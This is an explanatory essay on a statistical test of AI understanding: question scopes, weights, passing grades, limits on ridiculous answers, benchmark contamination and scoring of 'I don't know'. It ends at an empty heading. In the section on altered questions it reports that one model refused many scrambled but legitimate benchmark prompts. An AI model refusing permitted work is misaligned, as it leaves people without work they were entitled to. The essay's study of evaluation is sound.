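# Testing whether an AI agent understands a subject: question scope, passing grade and pass/fail verdicts

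## What the test is and where it comes from

One way to judge whether a person or machine understands a subject is to fix a large set of questions about it, ask the agent a random sample of them, and score the answers. The agent counts as understanding the subject if its average score is high and it almost never gives an absurd answer. Leyton-Brown and Shoham formulated this test mathematically in *Understanding Understanding* (2024). They had large language models in mind, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but the test also applies to people. Most of its parts are decades older than language models and come from educational measurement, the field that studies how to build examinations and interpret their results.

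### The dispute behind it

Researchers disagree about whether language models understand anything, and often about what understanding means. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Harvard researcher Keyon Vafa said there was "definitely no consensus" on the meaning. Vafa looks for a world model, a stable internal picture of how things work that carries over to unfamiliar cases. A language model can say in what order to stack a marble, a beach ball and a stove pot, though the question is presumably new to it. Vafa counts this in the model's favour, but finds that such world models often fail under closer inspection. A Harvard philosopher in the same article held that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not, a requirement on which the quality of its answers has no bearing.

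AI's better performance has not ended the argument about understanding. In November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Michael Rubinstein (2026), an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The first version of the proof is roughly 250,000 pages long, and human mathematicians will need a while to work through it. *From Solving to “Digesting”*, a mathematician's article in Nautilus about this and similar results, still separates solving from understanding. It says that mathematics is about seeing why a proof works and extending it to new settings, and that this understanding could vanish now that AI can supply the proof.

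Leyton-Brown and Shoham list the usual sceptical arguments: that models do statistics instead of reasoning, handle syntax without semantics, or lack a world model, any intention to communicate, or consciousness. They sympathise with the intuitions and accept some of the conclusions, but they find the arguments weak. They object that the arguments are vague. If models lack semantics, for example, it is unclear whether a mapping from phrases to a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) would supply it. They also object that the arguments assert requirements for understanding that explain nothing. If one person insists that understanding needs a world model and another denies it, the two have nothing more to discuss.

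To address this, they define understanding by something that can be counted. Like the Turing test, their definition considers only the agent's answers, a choice they defend from the pragmatist tradition in philosophy. Two people who accept the same questions, scoring and thresholds can use it to settle whether a given agent meets them, though a sceptic can fairly reply that the definition is one more assertion about what understanding is.

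The pair also had a practical motive. Language models of the time were sometimes brilliant and sometimes ridiculous, seldom admitted ignorance and did not explain their output. The framework addresses each of these faults. Shoham had presented some of the ideas at a Stanford seminar in May 2023. According to the announcement, Stanford HAI's *Yoav Shoham* (2023), he agreed with Turing on whether machines can understand, and thought language models "as currently built" were necessary but not sufficient for understanding.

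### Understanding of what?

Understanding is always of something, such as arithmetic, magnetism or Buddhism, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham build the definition on this observation. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues from philosophy, psychology and computer science, likewise puts questions about understanding in the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T a target, and recommends specifying both. In "Do language models understand language?", S could be the whole class of models, one trained model, or a trained model with internet access, and T could be word meanings or English syntax. The answer can depend on which S and T are chosen.

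Naming a subject does not specify precisely enough what an agent must understand. A teacher who says that a 10th grader understands arithmetic expects far less than a mathematician who says it of a Fields Medal winner. Leyton-Brown and Shoham therefore replace the name with a question scope, which is a set of questions that represents the subject, each with a probability of being asked. The examiner need not write out the questions, because a short procedure can generate them. For arithmetic, the procedure could draw two numbers between 0 and 1,000,000 and one of the four operations, then ask for the result. Someone who thinks this scope represents arithmetic poorly can point to what it leaves out, such as fractions or word problems.

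Leyton-Brown and Shoham treat understanding a question's language and understanding its subject as two different scopes. They use this distinction to answer the possible objection that a person can understand a question and still be unable to answer it. Someone who follows every word of a question about the Second World War understands English, but if they can answer no question about the war, they do not understand its history.

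### The definition

The formal version has two parts, a domain and a criterion. The domain is a list of four things, (Q, Δ, A, S):

- Q is the set of questions.
- Δ is a probability distribution over Q, which holds the weights. They can reflect how common, how important or how difficult the questions are.
- A is the set of possible answers, and "I don't know" is always one of them.
- S is the scoring function. For a question q and an answer a, S(q, a) is a number from 0 to 1.

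A score of exactly 0 marks an answer as ridiculous, so an ordinary wrong answer must score a little more than 0. The score for "I don't know" depends on the question. It might be 0 for "what is 1 + 1?" and high for an unsolved problem.

The criterion is a pair of numbers, (PG, RID). PG is the passing grade, the lowest expected score that counts as understanding; 0.7 is one suggested value. RID is the ridiculousness limit, the highest allowed probability of a ridiculous answer, and it is far smaller than PG. Write ans(q) for the agent's answer to question q. The agent understands the scope if, and only if, both of these hold when q comes from Δ:

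E[S(q, ans(q))] ≥ PG

P[S(q, ans(q)) = 0] ≤ RID

The upper line concerns the expected score, which is the sum of the agent's scores on the questions, each multiplied by that question's weight. The lower line concerns the total weight of the questions to which the agent gives a ridiculous answer.

A scope of four questions is too small to be of interest, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose the questions have weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the agent scores 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0 on them. Its expected score is 0.4 + 0.27 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.77, which is above a passing grade of 0.7. But the agent still fails, because its probability of giving a ridiculous answer is 0.1, which exceeds any sensible limit. An agent that scored 0.6 on every question would give no ridiculous answers, but would fail because its average is too low. Raising the passing grade doesn't adequately replace the limit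 on ridiculous answers, since an agent with an expected score of 0.8 could still give a ridiculous answer one time in five if its other answers were perfect.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded in 2024 that language models passed in very narrow scopes, such as naming capital cities, and failed in larger or more demanding ones. Their evidence was a ChatGPT session from November 2023 and their remark that such failures were not rare, rather than a scored random sample. They asked ChatGPT which of two events began first, though the facts they supplied did not settle the order. ChatGPT gave one order, then the other after a follow-up question. Their verdict applies to the models of that time, and models have since become much more capable. But even a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not measure a model's average score over a stated scope or how often it gives absurd answers.

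### An agent sits a chemistry test

Suppose the scope is school chemistry, including balancing equations, molar masses, and acids and bases. An examiner draws 1,000 questions at random according to their weights, and an agent answers all of them. Giving the mass of a mole of water as 16 grams instead of 18 is an ordinary mistake and scores perhaps 0.2. Giving it as 18 tonnes is ridiculous and scores 0. Over the whole test, the agent averages 0.85 and gives two ridiculous answers.

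The examiner has set the passing grade at 0.8 and the ridiculousness limit at 0.0005, or one answer in 2,000. An agent exactly at that limit would have about a 95% chance of answering 100 random questions without a ridiculous answer. The examiner has also set an error allowance, δ, of 0.05, which is the highest acceptable probability of a wrong verdict, whether a false pass (passing an agent that does not meet the criterion) or a false fail (failing one that does).

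The agent's average is 0.05 above the passing grade, but its observed rate of ridiculous answers, 2 in 1,000 (0.002), is four times the limit. The examiner can't reach a verdict from these comparisons alone, because the definition covers the whole scope and the examiner has seen answers to only a small part of it. An agent whose true rate was exactly at the limit would give an average of 0.5 ridiculous answers per 1,000 questions, but it could give two by chance. The examiner might pass the agent, fail it, or decide that 1,000 questions are too few to tell.

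### Mastery as a share of a universe of items

An educational tester in 1975 would have recognized much of this. Standard examinations at mid-century were mostly norm-referenced, meaning that a score showed how a student ranked against other students. In 1963 the psychologist Robert Glaser argued for criterion-referenced tests, whose scores would show how competent a student was without reference to anyone else. The tester then has to specify what the student should be competent at. Some testers did this by defining a universe of test items (questions or tasks), from which they drew at random.

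Foster and Palmer's annotated bibliography, *Randomly Parallel Tests*, traces the random drawing of test items to Frederic Lord, who in 1955 described test forms that each consist of a random sample from one population of items. In 1968, H. G. Osburn extended the idea with the "universe-defined" test, in which the tester explicitly defines the universe of items and samples from it at random. A student's score on such a test is an unbiased estimate of the score the student would get on the entire universe. The score on any one sample may be too high or too low, but the errors average out to zero over all the samples the tester might have drawn.

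In the same year Wells Hively and two colleagues built such a test for arithmetic. They wrote "item forms", sets of rules that each generate problems of one kind, and assembled every test by taking one random problem from each form and shuffling the order. The arithmetic generator that Leyton-Brown and Shoham describe is effectively an item form. Hively's students were in the Job Corps, a US federal training programme. Some of them had been skipping the lessons, failing the ordinary test, asking what they had got wrong, and immediately sitting the same test again. Fresh random problems at each sitting removed the advantage of doing this. The tests were highly reliable, but the researchers had doubts about how far the scores generalised to the domains.

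"Domain-referenced" gradually replaced "universe-defined" as the name for these tests. Jason Millman wrote in 1973 on how to set their passing scores and lengths. In 1974 he insisted that testers should not select items by difficulty, because doing so "destroys the random selection process", and Hively edited a book on the method. Foster and Palmer write that testers had largely forgotten the method by the late 1970s, mainly because they lacked the technology to produce and sample enough good items. That explanation is plausible, but Foster and Palmer work for Caveon, a test-security firm that sells such technology. The method also faced substantive objections. Lee Cronbach and colleagues had noted in 1963 that universes of items are usually vaguely defined and that strict random sampling never occurs in practice.

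*Toward an Integration of Theory and Method for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, which Hambleton and Novick presented in 1972, describes how a score becomes a verdict. Each student has a mastery level π, which may be the proportion of items in the domain that the student could answer correctly. The tester picks a threshold π₀, which Hambleton and Novick call "somewhat arbitrary", and a student at or above it is a master. Since nobody can administer the whole domain, the tester estimates π from a sample and will sometimes pass a non-master or fail a master. *Test Length and Accuracy of Pass/Fail Decisions in CRM* (De Gruijter, 1985) presents the same scheme as general practice in the field. The threshold is normally below 100%. One reason, which Shepard gives in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, is that competent adults make occasional mistakes when they balance a checkbook.

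Hambleton and Novick weighted the two errors by how serious each would be. Suppose that a false pass is eight times as serious as a false fail, and that a student has, given the test results, an 85% chance of being a master. Passing the student carries an expected loss of 8 × 0.15 = 1.2, and failing the student a loss of 1 × 0.85 = 0.85, so the tester fails the student. With these weights, a pass requires a probability of mastery of about 0.89. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's 2024 test doesn't weight the errors and instead caps the probability of a wrong verdict at δ.

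### What is new in the 2024 version

Leyton-Brown and Shoham wrote that they knew of no earlier rigorous theory of understanding that could settle whether language models understand. Their bibliography includes educational thinkers such as John Dewey and Benjamin Bloom, but not Osburn, Hively or Millman. The claim is defensible, because those three wrote about mastery and mostly wanted to know whether a student was ready for the next lesson. But the condition on the expected score is close to the old mastery rule. If every right answer scores 1, every wrong answer scores 0, and all items have equal weight, the expected score is π.

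Unlike the mastery rule, the 2024 definition has a category for ridiculous answers, which score 0. Under the mastery rule, a student who gets 80% of the domain right receives the same verdict whether the other 20% of answers are near misses or nonsense. The 2024 definition distinguishes these cases by limiting ridiculous answers, which is the largest change to the criterion itself.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham's statistics are also more general than De Gruijter's. He and the earlier testers whose methods he reviews relied on the binomial model, in which each answer is right or wrong and the number of right answers behaves like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. Leyton-Brown and Shoham use a Chernoff bound, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. The bound holds for any scores from 0 to 1, so an examiner can give partial credit. It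 requires the examiner to draw the questions independently, but it holds for any size of scope and any weights.

Finally, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give credit for explanations and quantify what an explanation is worth. If an agent backs its answer to one multiplication problem with a program that multiplies any two numbers, the examiner can credit it for all the multiplication problems in the scope and use the remaining questions to test other parts of the scope. This assumes both that the agent really used the procedure it offered and that it would apply the procedure reliably to every other question of the kind. They describe the second assumption as "even more optimistic" than the first.

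## Choosing the questions: fixed and expanding scopes

Before scoring any answers, the examiner has to decide which questions represent the subject and how much each one counts. The same agent giving the same answers can pass on one reasonable scope and fail on another. Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge that the boundaries of the scope may be fuzzy, but they take the scope as given in their mathematics.

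### Lists, rules and syllabuses

The simplest way to specify a scope is to list every question in it, such as what the capital of each country is. A list leaves no doubt about what is in the scope, and if it is short, the examiner can ask every question and needs no statistics. But few subjects are that small, and an agent can memorise the answers to a published list. An agent that has done so gets a perfect score and, by the definition, understands the scope. This seems right for capital cities, where there is little else to know, but wrong for arithmetic.

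A generating rule can produce far more questions than anyone could memorise. The arithmetic rule described earlier yields about 4 trillion if it draws only whole numbers. The rule also sets the weights, even if its author never considered them. About 90% of the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000,000 have six digits, so roughly four questions in five involve two six-digit numbers, and hardly any resemble the sums people do in shops.

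Rules can define the full set of questions for only a few subjects. Linn reviewed the attempts in *Issues of Validity for Criterion-Referenced Measures* (1980) and found that arithmetic was still the main example of a completely specified domain. In 1970 Bormuth had proposed rules for turning text into questions, but some of the resulting questions were meaningless and many were trivial compared with those of experienced writers. In 1975 Finn refined the method by using word counts to select the more informative sentences. Linn thought this helped but still missed many of the questions judges would prefer for assessing understanding.

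For most subjects the examiner therefore uses a syllabus instead, which is a table of topics with a weight for each, and a committee writes questions to fit it. A table for school chemistry might give 30% to balancing equations, 30% to molar masses and 40% to acids and bases, without specifying how hard the questions on acids should be. Linn recommended a check that Cronbach had suggested in 1971, in which the examiner gives two teams the same table, has them write tests independently, and compares the results. If one agent scores 0.85 on the first team's test and 0.65 on the second's, the table has not defined a scope, and there is no single expected score to estimate.

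### Rephrasings and obvious questions

Leyton-Brown and Shoham hold that if a question is in the scope, its natural rephrasings should be too, so that an agent cannot pass by fitting its answers to particular wordings. For example, an agent that can give the mass of a mole of water but cannot say how many grams a mole of H₂O weighs has memorized a sentence without learning much chemistry. It makes sense for the rephrasings to share the weight of the original question, since otherwise a question with 20 natural wordings would count 20 times.

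Deciding which rephrasings are natural takes judgement, and translation is a hard case. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) wrote matching school mathematics problems in 15 languages. They estimate that a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) performs about as well in Marathi as a 10-billion-parameter model does in English. The Marathi versions arguably belong in the scope if the claim is that a model understands arithmetic, but they don't if the claim is that it can help English-speaking pupils.

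Examiners also tend to leave out questions that are too obvious to think of, such as whether water is still water after someone pours it into another glass. Leyton-Brown and Shoham are unsure how much this matters, because an agent without such background knowledge should eventually fail harder questions too. That expectation is reasonable for people but less safe for language models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) noted in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that the models of the time could solve very hard college mathematics but still struggled with some basic arithmetic. Models have improved a good deal since, but including a few obvious questions takes the examiner almost no effort.

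### How the weights decide a verdict

Suppose an agent scores 0.95 on the easy questions in a scope and 0.40 on the hard ones. If the easy questions carry 80% of the weight, its expected score is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84. If the two groups carry equal weight, it is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.675. With a passing grade of 0.7 or 0.8, the agent passes under the first weighting and fails under the second, even though its answers are the same. At a passing grade of 0.8, it fails when the easy questions carry less than about 73% of the weight.

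With real scores, too, the weighting of question sets can decide whether a model passes. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen models on four sets of medical questions in September 2026. GPT-OSS 20B, a small model from OpenAI, correctly answered 85.3% of the questions from the US medical licensing examination and 68.8% of those from Indian entrance examinations. Weighting these two sets 80/20 gives it 82.0%, and weighting them equally gives it 77.1%, so with a passing grade of 80% it passes under the first weighting and fails under the second. For their overall figures, Nananukul and Kejriwal weight each set by its number of questions. This is a common default, but it makes the American examination count for 41% of the total only because that set has the most questions.

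There is no general rule for choosing the right weights. A pharmacist's everyday questions are mostly easy, but mistakes on the rare ones can be dangerous, so weighting questions by frequency would produce a different test from weighting them by importance. An examiner can still fix the weights and explain them before seeing any answers.

### Whether the scope represents the subject

Construct validity is the degree to which a test result supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test for things they could not observe directly, such as personality. Leyton-Brown and Shoham define understanding a scope in terms of performance over it. But people will read the result as a statement about a subject such as chemistry or medicine, and how well the result supports that reading depends on how closely the scope matches the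 subject.

Even questions that match the domain perfectly don't support every conclusion about a student. Linn argued that random sampling from a well-defined domain supports the descriptive claim that the student would answer between y and z percent of the whole domain correctly under identical conditions. Calling a low scorer incompetent requires other evidence. If the examiner mistakenly allows far too little time, for example, the questions still represent the domain, but a low score may only show that the student is slow.

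*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined the construct validity of benchmarks, meaning whether these standard question sets for comparing language models measure what they are supposed to measure. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model screened these down to 522. From these, 29 experts selected 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark. They recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, how its creators chose and scored the questions, and what they claimed. Reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the percentages are approximate.

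Almost all of the papers had some weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 39% relied at least partly on data that were easy to get. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered any evidence that their benchmark measured the right thing.

Only 17% of the benchmarks used any random sampling from a defined set of questions, which is the most damaging figure for a test of understanding. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's guarantee about wrong verdicts depends on random draws, so it does not cover scores on the other 83%. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, an American mathematics competition taken without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic manageable, so a model's score may not predict how it does with larger numbers.

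Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, treats benchmark scores as noisy signs of a few underlying capabilities. Social scientists had already tried this with the statistical models they use for human abilities, but the main "capability" they found mostly reflected the language model's size. In Kearns's statistical model, size can affect capabilities, capabilities can affect scores, and scores can contain measurement error. It predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing computer science method, which derives capabilities from benchmark scores but ignores measurement error.

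Zhou and colleagues analyzed the questions instead. They wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of a particular field it requires, and had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. They found that many benchmarks lacked questions at some levels of the ability they were supposed to measure, or also required other abilities. An examiner could check the questions in a chemistry scope the same way, and might find that the hard ones are hard only because of the arithmetic.

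### Leaked and memorised questions

A language model learns from large amounts of text, much of it from the web, and this text may include the test questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose that 1% of a scope has leaked, and that an agent scores 1.0 on the leaked questions and 0.6 on the rest. Its expected score on questions drawn at random from the whole scope is 0.604. But if the examiner draws every question from the leaked 1%, perhaps because those questions are already published and easy to use, the agent scores 1.0.

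It is hard to show that a model has memorised a question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that questions from MMLU, a popular benchmark covering many school and university subjects, are widely available online, but adds that this does not prove any model has memorised them.

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs of memorization by showing the models only the answer choices and asking them to reconstruct the question. The best two models managed this for about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest for 9%. Reconstruction suggests familiarity but does not prove it, because a model can sometimes infer the question from distinctive choices. Failure does not prove that the question was new, either. On average the models were 7.4 percentage points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct. Even so, every model correctly answered between 56% and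 71% of the questions without being able to reconstruct them. Familiarity probably raises the scores somewhat, but it does not account for most of them.

Keeping some questions secret allows a more direct comparison. Epoch AI, a research group, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that OpenAI funded. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, Tier 4, and Epoch withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of the withheld ones. If the model had benefited from seeing the shared problems beforehand, one would expect it to do better on those. It did so on the easier tiers, by 52% to 42%, but neither difference was statistically significant. With so few problems, the check could only have detected a large effect.

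### What happens when researchers alter the questions

If an agent has memorised a question, changing the question should lower its score. The best-known experiment of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates with variable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. For 21 of the 25 models tested, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the range of scores on the new versions. Some models' scores also varied widely between batches of new versions, in one case by more than 12 percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected contamination and suggested that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning. The paper's most quoted figure, a drop of up to 65%, comes from a separate experiment that added an irrelevant clause to the problems.

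Later work has weakened the evidence from the changed names and numbers. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models, all with publicly available weights, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. For five of those eight, the change was not significant under any of four other ways of presenting the task. The paper also notes that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, so harder arithmetic may explain part of the drop.

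Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, altered multiple-choice medical questions by replacing the correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 questions. All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%, with the others in between. They interpret this as a sign of pattern matching. But the altered questions are also harder, because the model has to reject every option offered instead of recognising a good one. Without results from doctors on the same 68 questions, it is difficult to say how much of the drop is specific to models.

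Newer models still lose accuracy when the format changes. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer choices and asked for free responses, average accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The drops ranged from about 24 to 40 percentage points and were largest for two models that specialise in medicine. Lucky guesses explain only about 6 points of the average drop, since a model that knew about 76% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest would score 82.3%. Some of the remaining gap may arise because a question about the best next step in treatment can have several defensible answers when the options aren't limited to four. Still, an examiner who includes the free-response versions in the scope will reach a very different verdict from one who does not.

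The effects of other alterations tested in 2026 depended on the model and the change. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the names in documents with fictitious ones and asked questions that required reasoning about the text. Where the replacement changed the correct answer, all nine models did significantly worse; on arithmetic questions, six of them dropped significantly, by about 5% to 7%. Where the answer stayed the same, results ranged from a drop of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5 points.

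In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled competition problems in 13 ways, such as by reversing the words or writing the text in a zigzag, and told the models how to decode them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly coped, Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the scrambled prompts, and the scores of models with public weights fell by up to 54% on average. People don't naturally phrase mathematics questions in these ways, so a failure is weak evidence about whether a model understands the mathematics.

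### Adding questions later

Leyton-Brown and Shoham leave expanding scopes to further research, but they describe how the need arises. An examiner starts with a scope, interacts with the agent, and finds relevant questions that nobody anticipated. The examiner then needs a policy on who may add questions, when, and how much the additions count.

Jilk (2021) gives detailed rules for the first two in *An Objective Laboratory Protocol for Evaluating Cognition of Non-Human Systems*, which aims to compare a machine with a typical person. Anyone may write a question, but they must first try it on a representative sample of people, who should average between 75% and 90% on open-ended questions. Jilk excludes any question on which people average less than 50%, because a challenger could otherwise make any system fail by asking about something obscure. Graders must also agree closely on how to score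 the answers. For a chemistry scope, the sensible comparison group would be students who have passed the course, not the general public.

The system's designers must not see the new questions before the test. The system, including its data and training, must also stay the same between challenges, because otherwise its designers could patch each failure as it appeared. Once challengers disclose their questions, the questions join a baseline set for later systems. A good score on the baseline is weaker evidence of understanding, since a designer could have stored the answers.

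An expected score needs weights, unlike Jilk's protocol, where each result just raises or lowers an observer's confidence in the system. If an agent scores 0.90 on the old questions and 0.40 on the additions, and the additions get a quarter of the weight, the new average is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.775. That meets a passing grade of 0.7 but not 0.8. If the additions have weight w, the average is 0.90 − 0.50w, which drops below 0.8 when w exceeds 0.20 and below 0.7 when w exceeds 0.40. An examiner who chooses w after seeing both scores is in effect choosing the verdict, so it would be better to base w on something independent of the agent, such as the share of the course that covers the new topics.

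### Questions chosen because the agent fails them

The score of 0.40 in this example has to come from a random sample of the additions, but people often find new questions by looking for failures. A challenger might try 300 chemistry questions on an agent, see 270 perfect answers and 30 worthless ones, and publish only the 30. The agent would then average 0 on the published questions, although it averaged 0.90 on all 300. A challenger who tried about 3,000 questions could collect 30 failures even from an agent that gets 99% right. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's procedure requires independent random draws, so the average on selected failures cannot estimate the expected score.

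An agent loses the full weight of any question on which it scores 0, so each failure lowers the highest expected score it can have. But in a scope of 4 trillion equally weighted questions, 30 failures lower that maximum by less than one part in a hundred billion.

The failures are more useful as clues. If 20 of the 30 involve working out which ingredient of a reaction runs out first, the examiner can write a rule that generates problems of this type, draw a fresh random sample, and give it to the agent. The agent's average on that sample is a legitimate estimate for this type of problem, and the examiner can include it in the overall score at whatever weight the type deserves.

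### Moving the goalposts

A developer whose model has passed may object that if critics can keep adding questions until the model fails, no model will ever count as understanding anything. Leyton-Brown and Shoham anticipate a version of this objection. They say users can extend the list of ridiculous answers after the fact, and concede that this makes the developer answerable to "unforeseen future tests". They think this "does not seem unfair" if the developer claims that the agent understands.

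Their reply concerns ridiculous answers, but it applies fairly naturally to new questions too. Someone who understands school chemistry should be able to handle a school chemistry question that no one planned to ask. The reply doesn't justify adding questions on quantum chemistry, which was never part of the claim. For each added question, the examiner can consider whether they would have accepted it as in scope before learning that the agent got it wrong. They can also give the added questions to people who are supposed to understand the subject. If those people also average 0.40, the examiner has made the test harder and has not exposed a weakness specific to the agent.

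Expanding the scope also doesn't invalidate an earlier pass. The agent still meets the criterion for the original scope, and its developer can still say so, provided that the claim names that scope.

### Refreshing a benchmark and replacing one

The questions in Multilingual GSM-Symbolic can change while its scope stays fixed. Enevoldsen and colleagues have published their code, so anyone can generate new versions of its 100 templates in each language, and a single template can yield millions. Memorized answers are of little use when the numbers change. But the 100 underlying problems stay the same, so an agent could still learn 100 solution methods. Because versions of one template are closely related, a large sample of them also carries less information than its size suggests. Errors in a template carry over to every version. One problem, for example, asked how much more likely one dice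 result was than another, which could mean a ratio or a difference, until the researchers reworded it.

FrontierMath's Tier 4 illustrates saturation, which occurs when scores are so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates the best models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for that model. The last score is not strictly comparable with the others because a June 2026 update, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. If all 19 errors had made the recorded answer wrong, a flawless model would have scored only about 62% on the old version. Some errors may have been minor, so the true ceiling was probably higher, but the changes to the questions could still account for some of the rise.

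Saturation is a bigger problem for ranking models than for testing understanding, where a score near 100% on a sound sample means that the agent has met the passing grade. Replacing the questions because they no longer separate the top models follows the approach of the old norm-referenced examinations, and it changes the subject being tested.

Adamczewski and Bloom set a much harder task in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Models had to prove or disprove 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, in a form that a computer can check and at a cost of up to $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and four other systems scored 0%. Bloom picked the problems from 652 candidates for their interest and difficulty, so the scores don't estimate how models would do on open problems in general. If an examiner nevertheless combined the two sets into one scope for research mathematics, GPT-6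 Astra would fall below a passing grade of 0.7 once the open problems had about 30% of the weight. That calculation gives a model no credit for admitting that it can't solve a problem, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham would score highly when nobody has solved it.

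## Scoring answers, including "I don't know"

After fixing the questions and their weights, the examiner scores the answers. Most tests of language models give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This scoring doesn't fit the definition of understanding, under which only ridiculous answers get 0.

### Why an ordinary mistake has to score something

Under right/wrong marking, every mistake scores 0 and therefore counts as ridiculous. With a ridiculousness limit of 0.0005, an agent would have to get at least 99.95% of the scope right, so a passing grade of 0.7 or 0.8 would never affect the verdict. "I don't know" usually scores 0 in these tests too, so it would count as ridiculous.

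Ordinary mistakes therefore need a small positive score, though Leyton-Brown and Shoham don't say how small. If an ordinary mistake scores 0.1 and a right answer scores 1, an agent that gets a share *a* of the questions right and makes ordinary mistakes on the rest averages 0.1 + 0.9*a*. It needs 78% right answers to reach a passing grade of 0.8. If ordinary mistakes score 0.01, it needs 79.8%. The exact score for a mistake has little effect on the average as long as it is low.

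An examiner can give partial credit to answers between fully right and completely wrong. In *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. They class 25 as partially correct, because it is accurate but not detailed enough, and 28.0 as incorrect. An examiner might score 24.8 as 1, 25 as 0.7 and 28.0 as 0.1, and keep 0 for an answer of 25 billion.

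Some newer tests give 0 for unacceptable behaviour. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists an office software test that scores the objectives a model completes but gives no credit if it violates a guardrail, and a coding test that gives 0 for failing any "blocking check". However, a model that completes no objectives but violates no guardrail presumably also scores 0 on the office test, so an examiner would have to separate the two kinds of zero before using these scores.

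A language model can also give different answers to the same question. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest that the scoring function could return the model's expected score over its possible answers. This works for the passing grade, but it can hide ridiculous answers. A model that is right four times in five and ridiculous the fifth time averages 0.8 on that question, well above 0. Counting ridiculous answers run by run is safer.

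### When it pays to say "I don't know"

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0.1, and "I don't know" 0.3. An agent that has a probability *p* of being right can expect *p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.9*p* from answering. This exceeds 0.3 when *p* is above 0.2/0.9, or about 22%. An agent that is 50% sure should answer, since it can expect 0.55, and one that is 10% sure should abstain, since it can expect only 0.19. In general, if a wrong answer scores *w* and "I don't know" scores *d*, answering pays when

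*p* > (*d* − *w*) / (1 − *w*)

The threshold rises if some of the agent's mistakes would be ridiculous. If half of its mistakes would be ridiculous, a mistake scores 0.05 on average and the agent needs to be about 26% sure of its answer.

No single value of *d* suits both 1 + 1 and an unsolved problem. If the question is whether P = NP, an open problem in computer science, the examiner can hardly reward a confident yes or no without a proof. The examiner also needs to revise the score when somebody solves the problem.

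An examiner can make agents more cautious by raising *d*, but only up to a limit. If *w* is 0.1, *d* has to be 0.775 for agents to answer only when they are at least 75% sure. An agent that says "I don't know" to every question then averages 0.775 and never says anything ridiculous, so it passes at a grade of 0.7 without knowing anything. To prevent this, the average score for "I don't know" over the whole scope has to stay below the passing grade. If *d* is the same for every question, the confidence threshold for answering must then also be below the passing grade, whatever a wrong answer scores.

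Leyton-Brown and Shoham say that scopes where "I don't know" scores highly on most questions will rarely be interesting. They make an exception for a scope of facts the agent cannot know, such as events after its training data ends, which would test whether it understands the limits of its knowledge. An agent that always answers "I don't know" deserves to pass that test.

### How right/wrong marking rewards guessing

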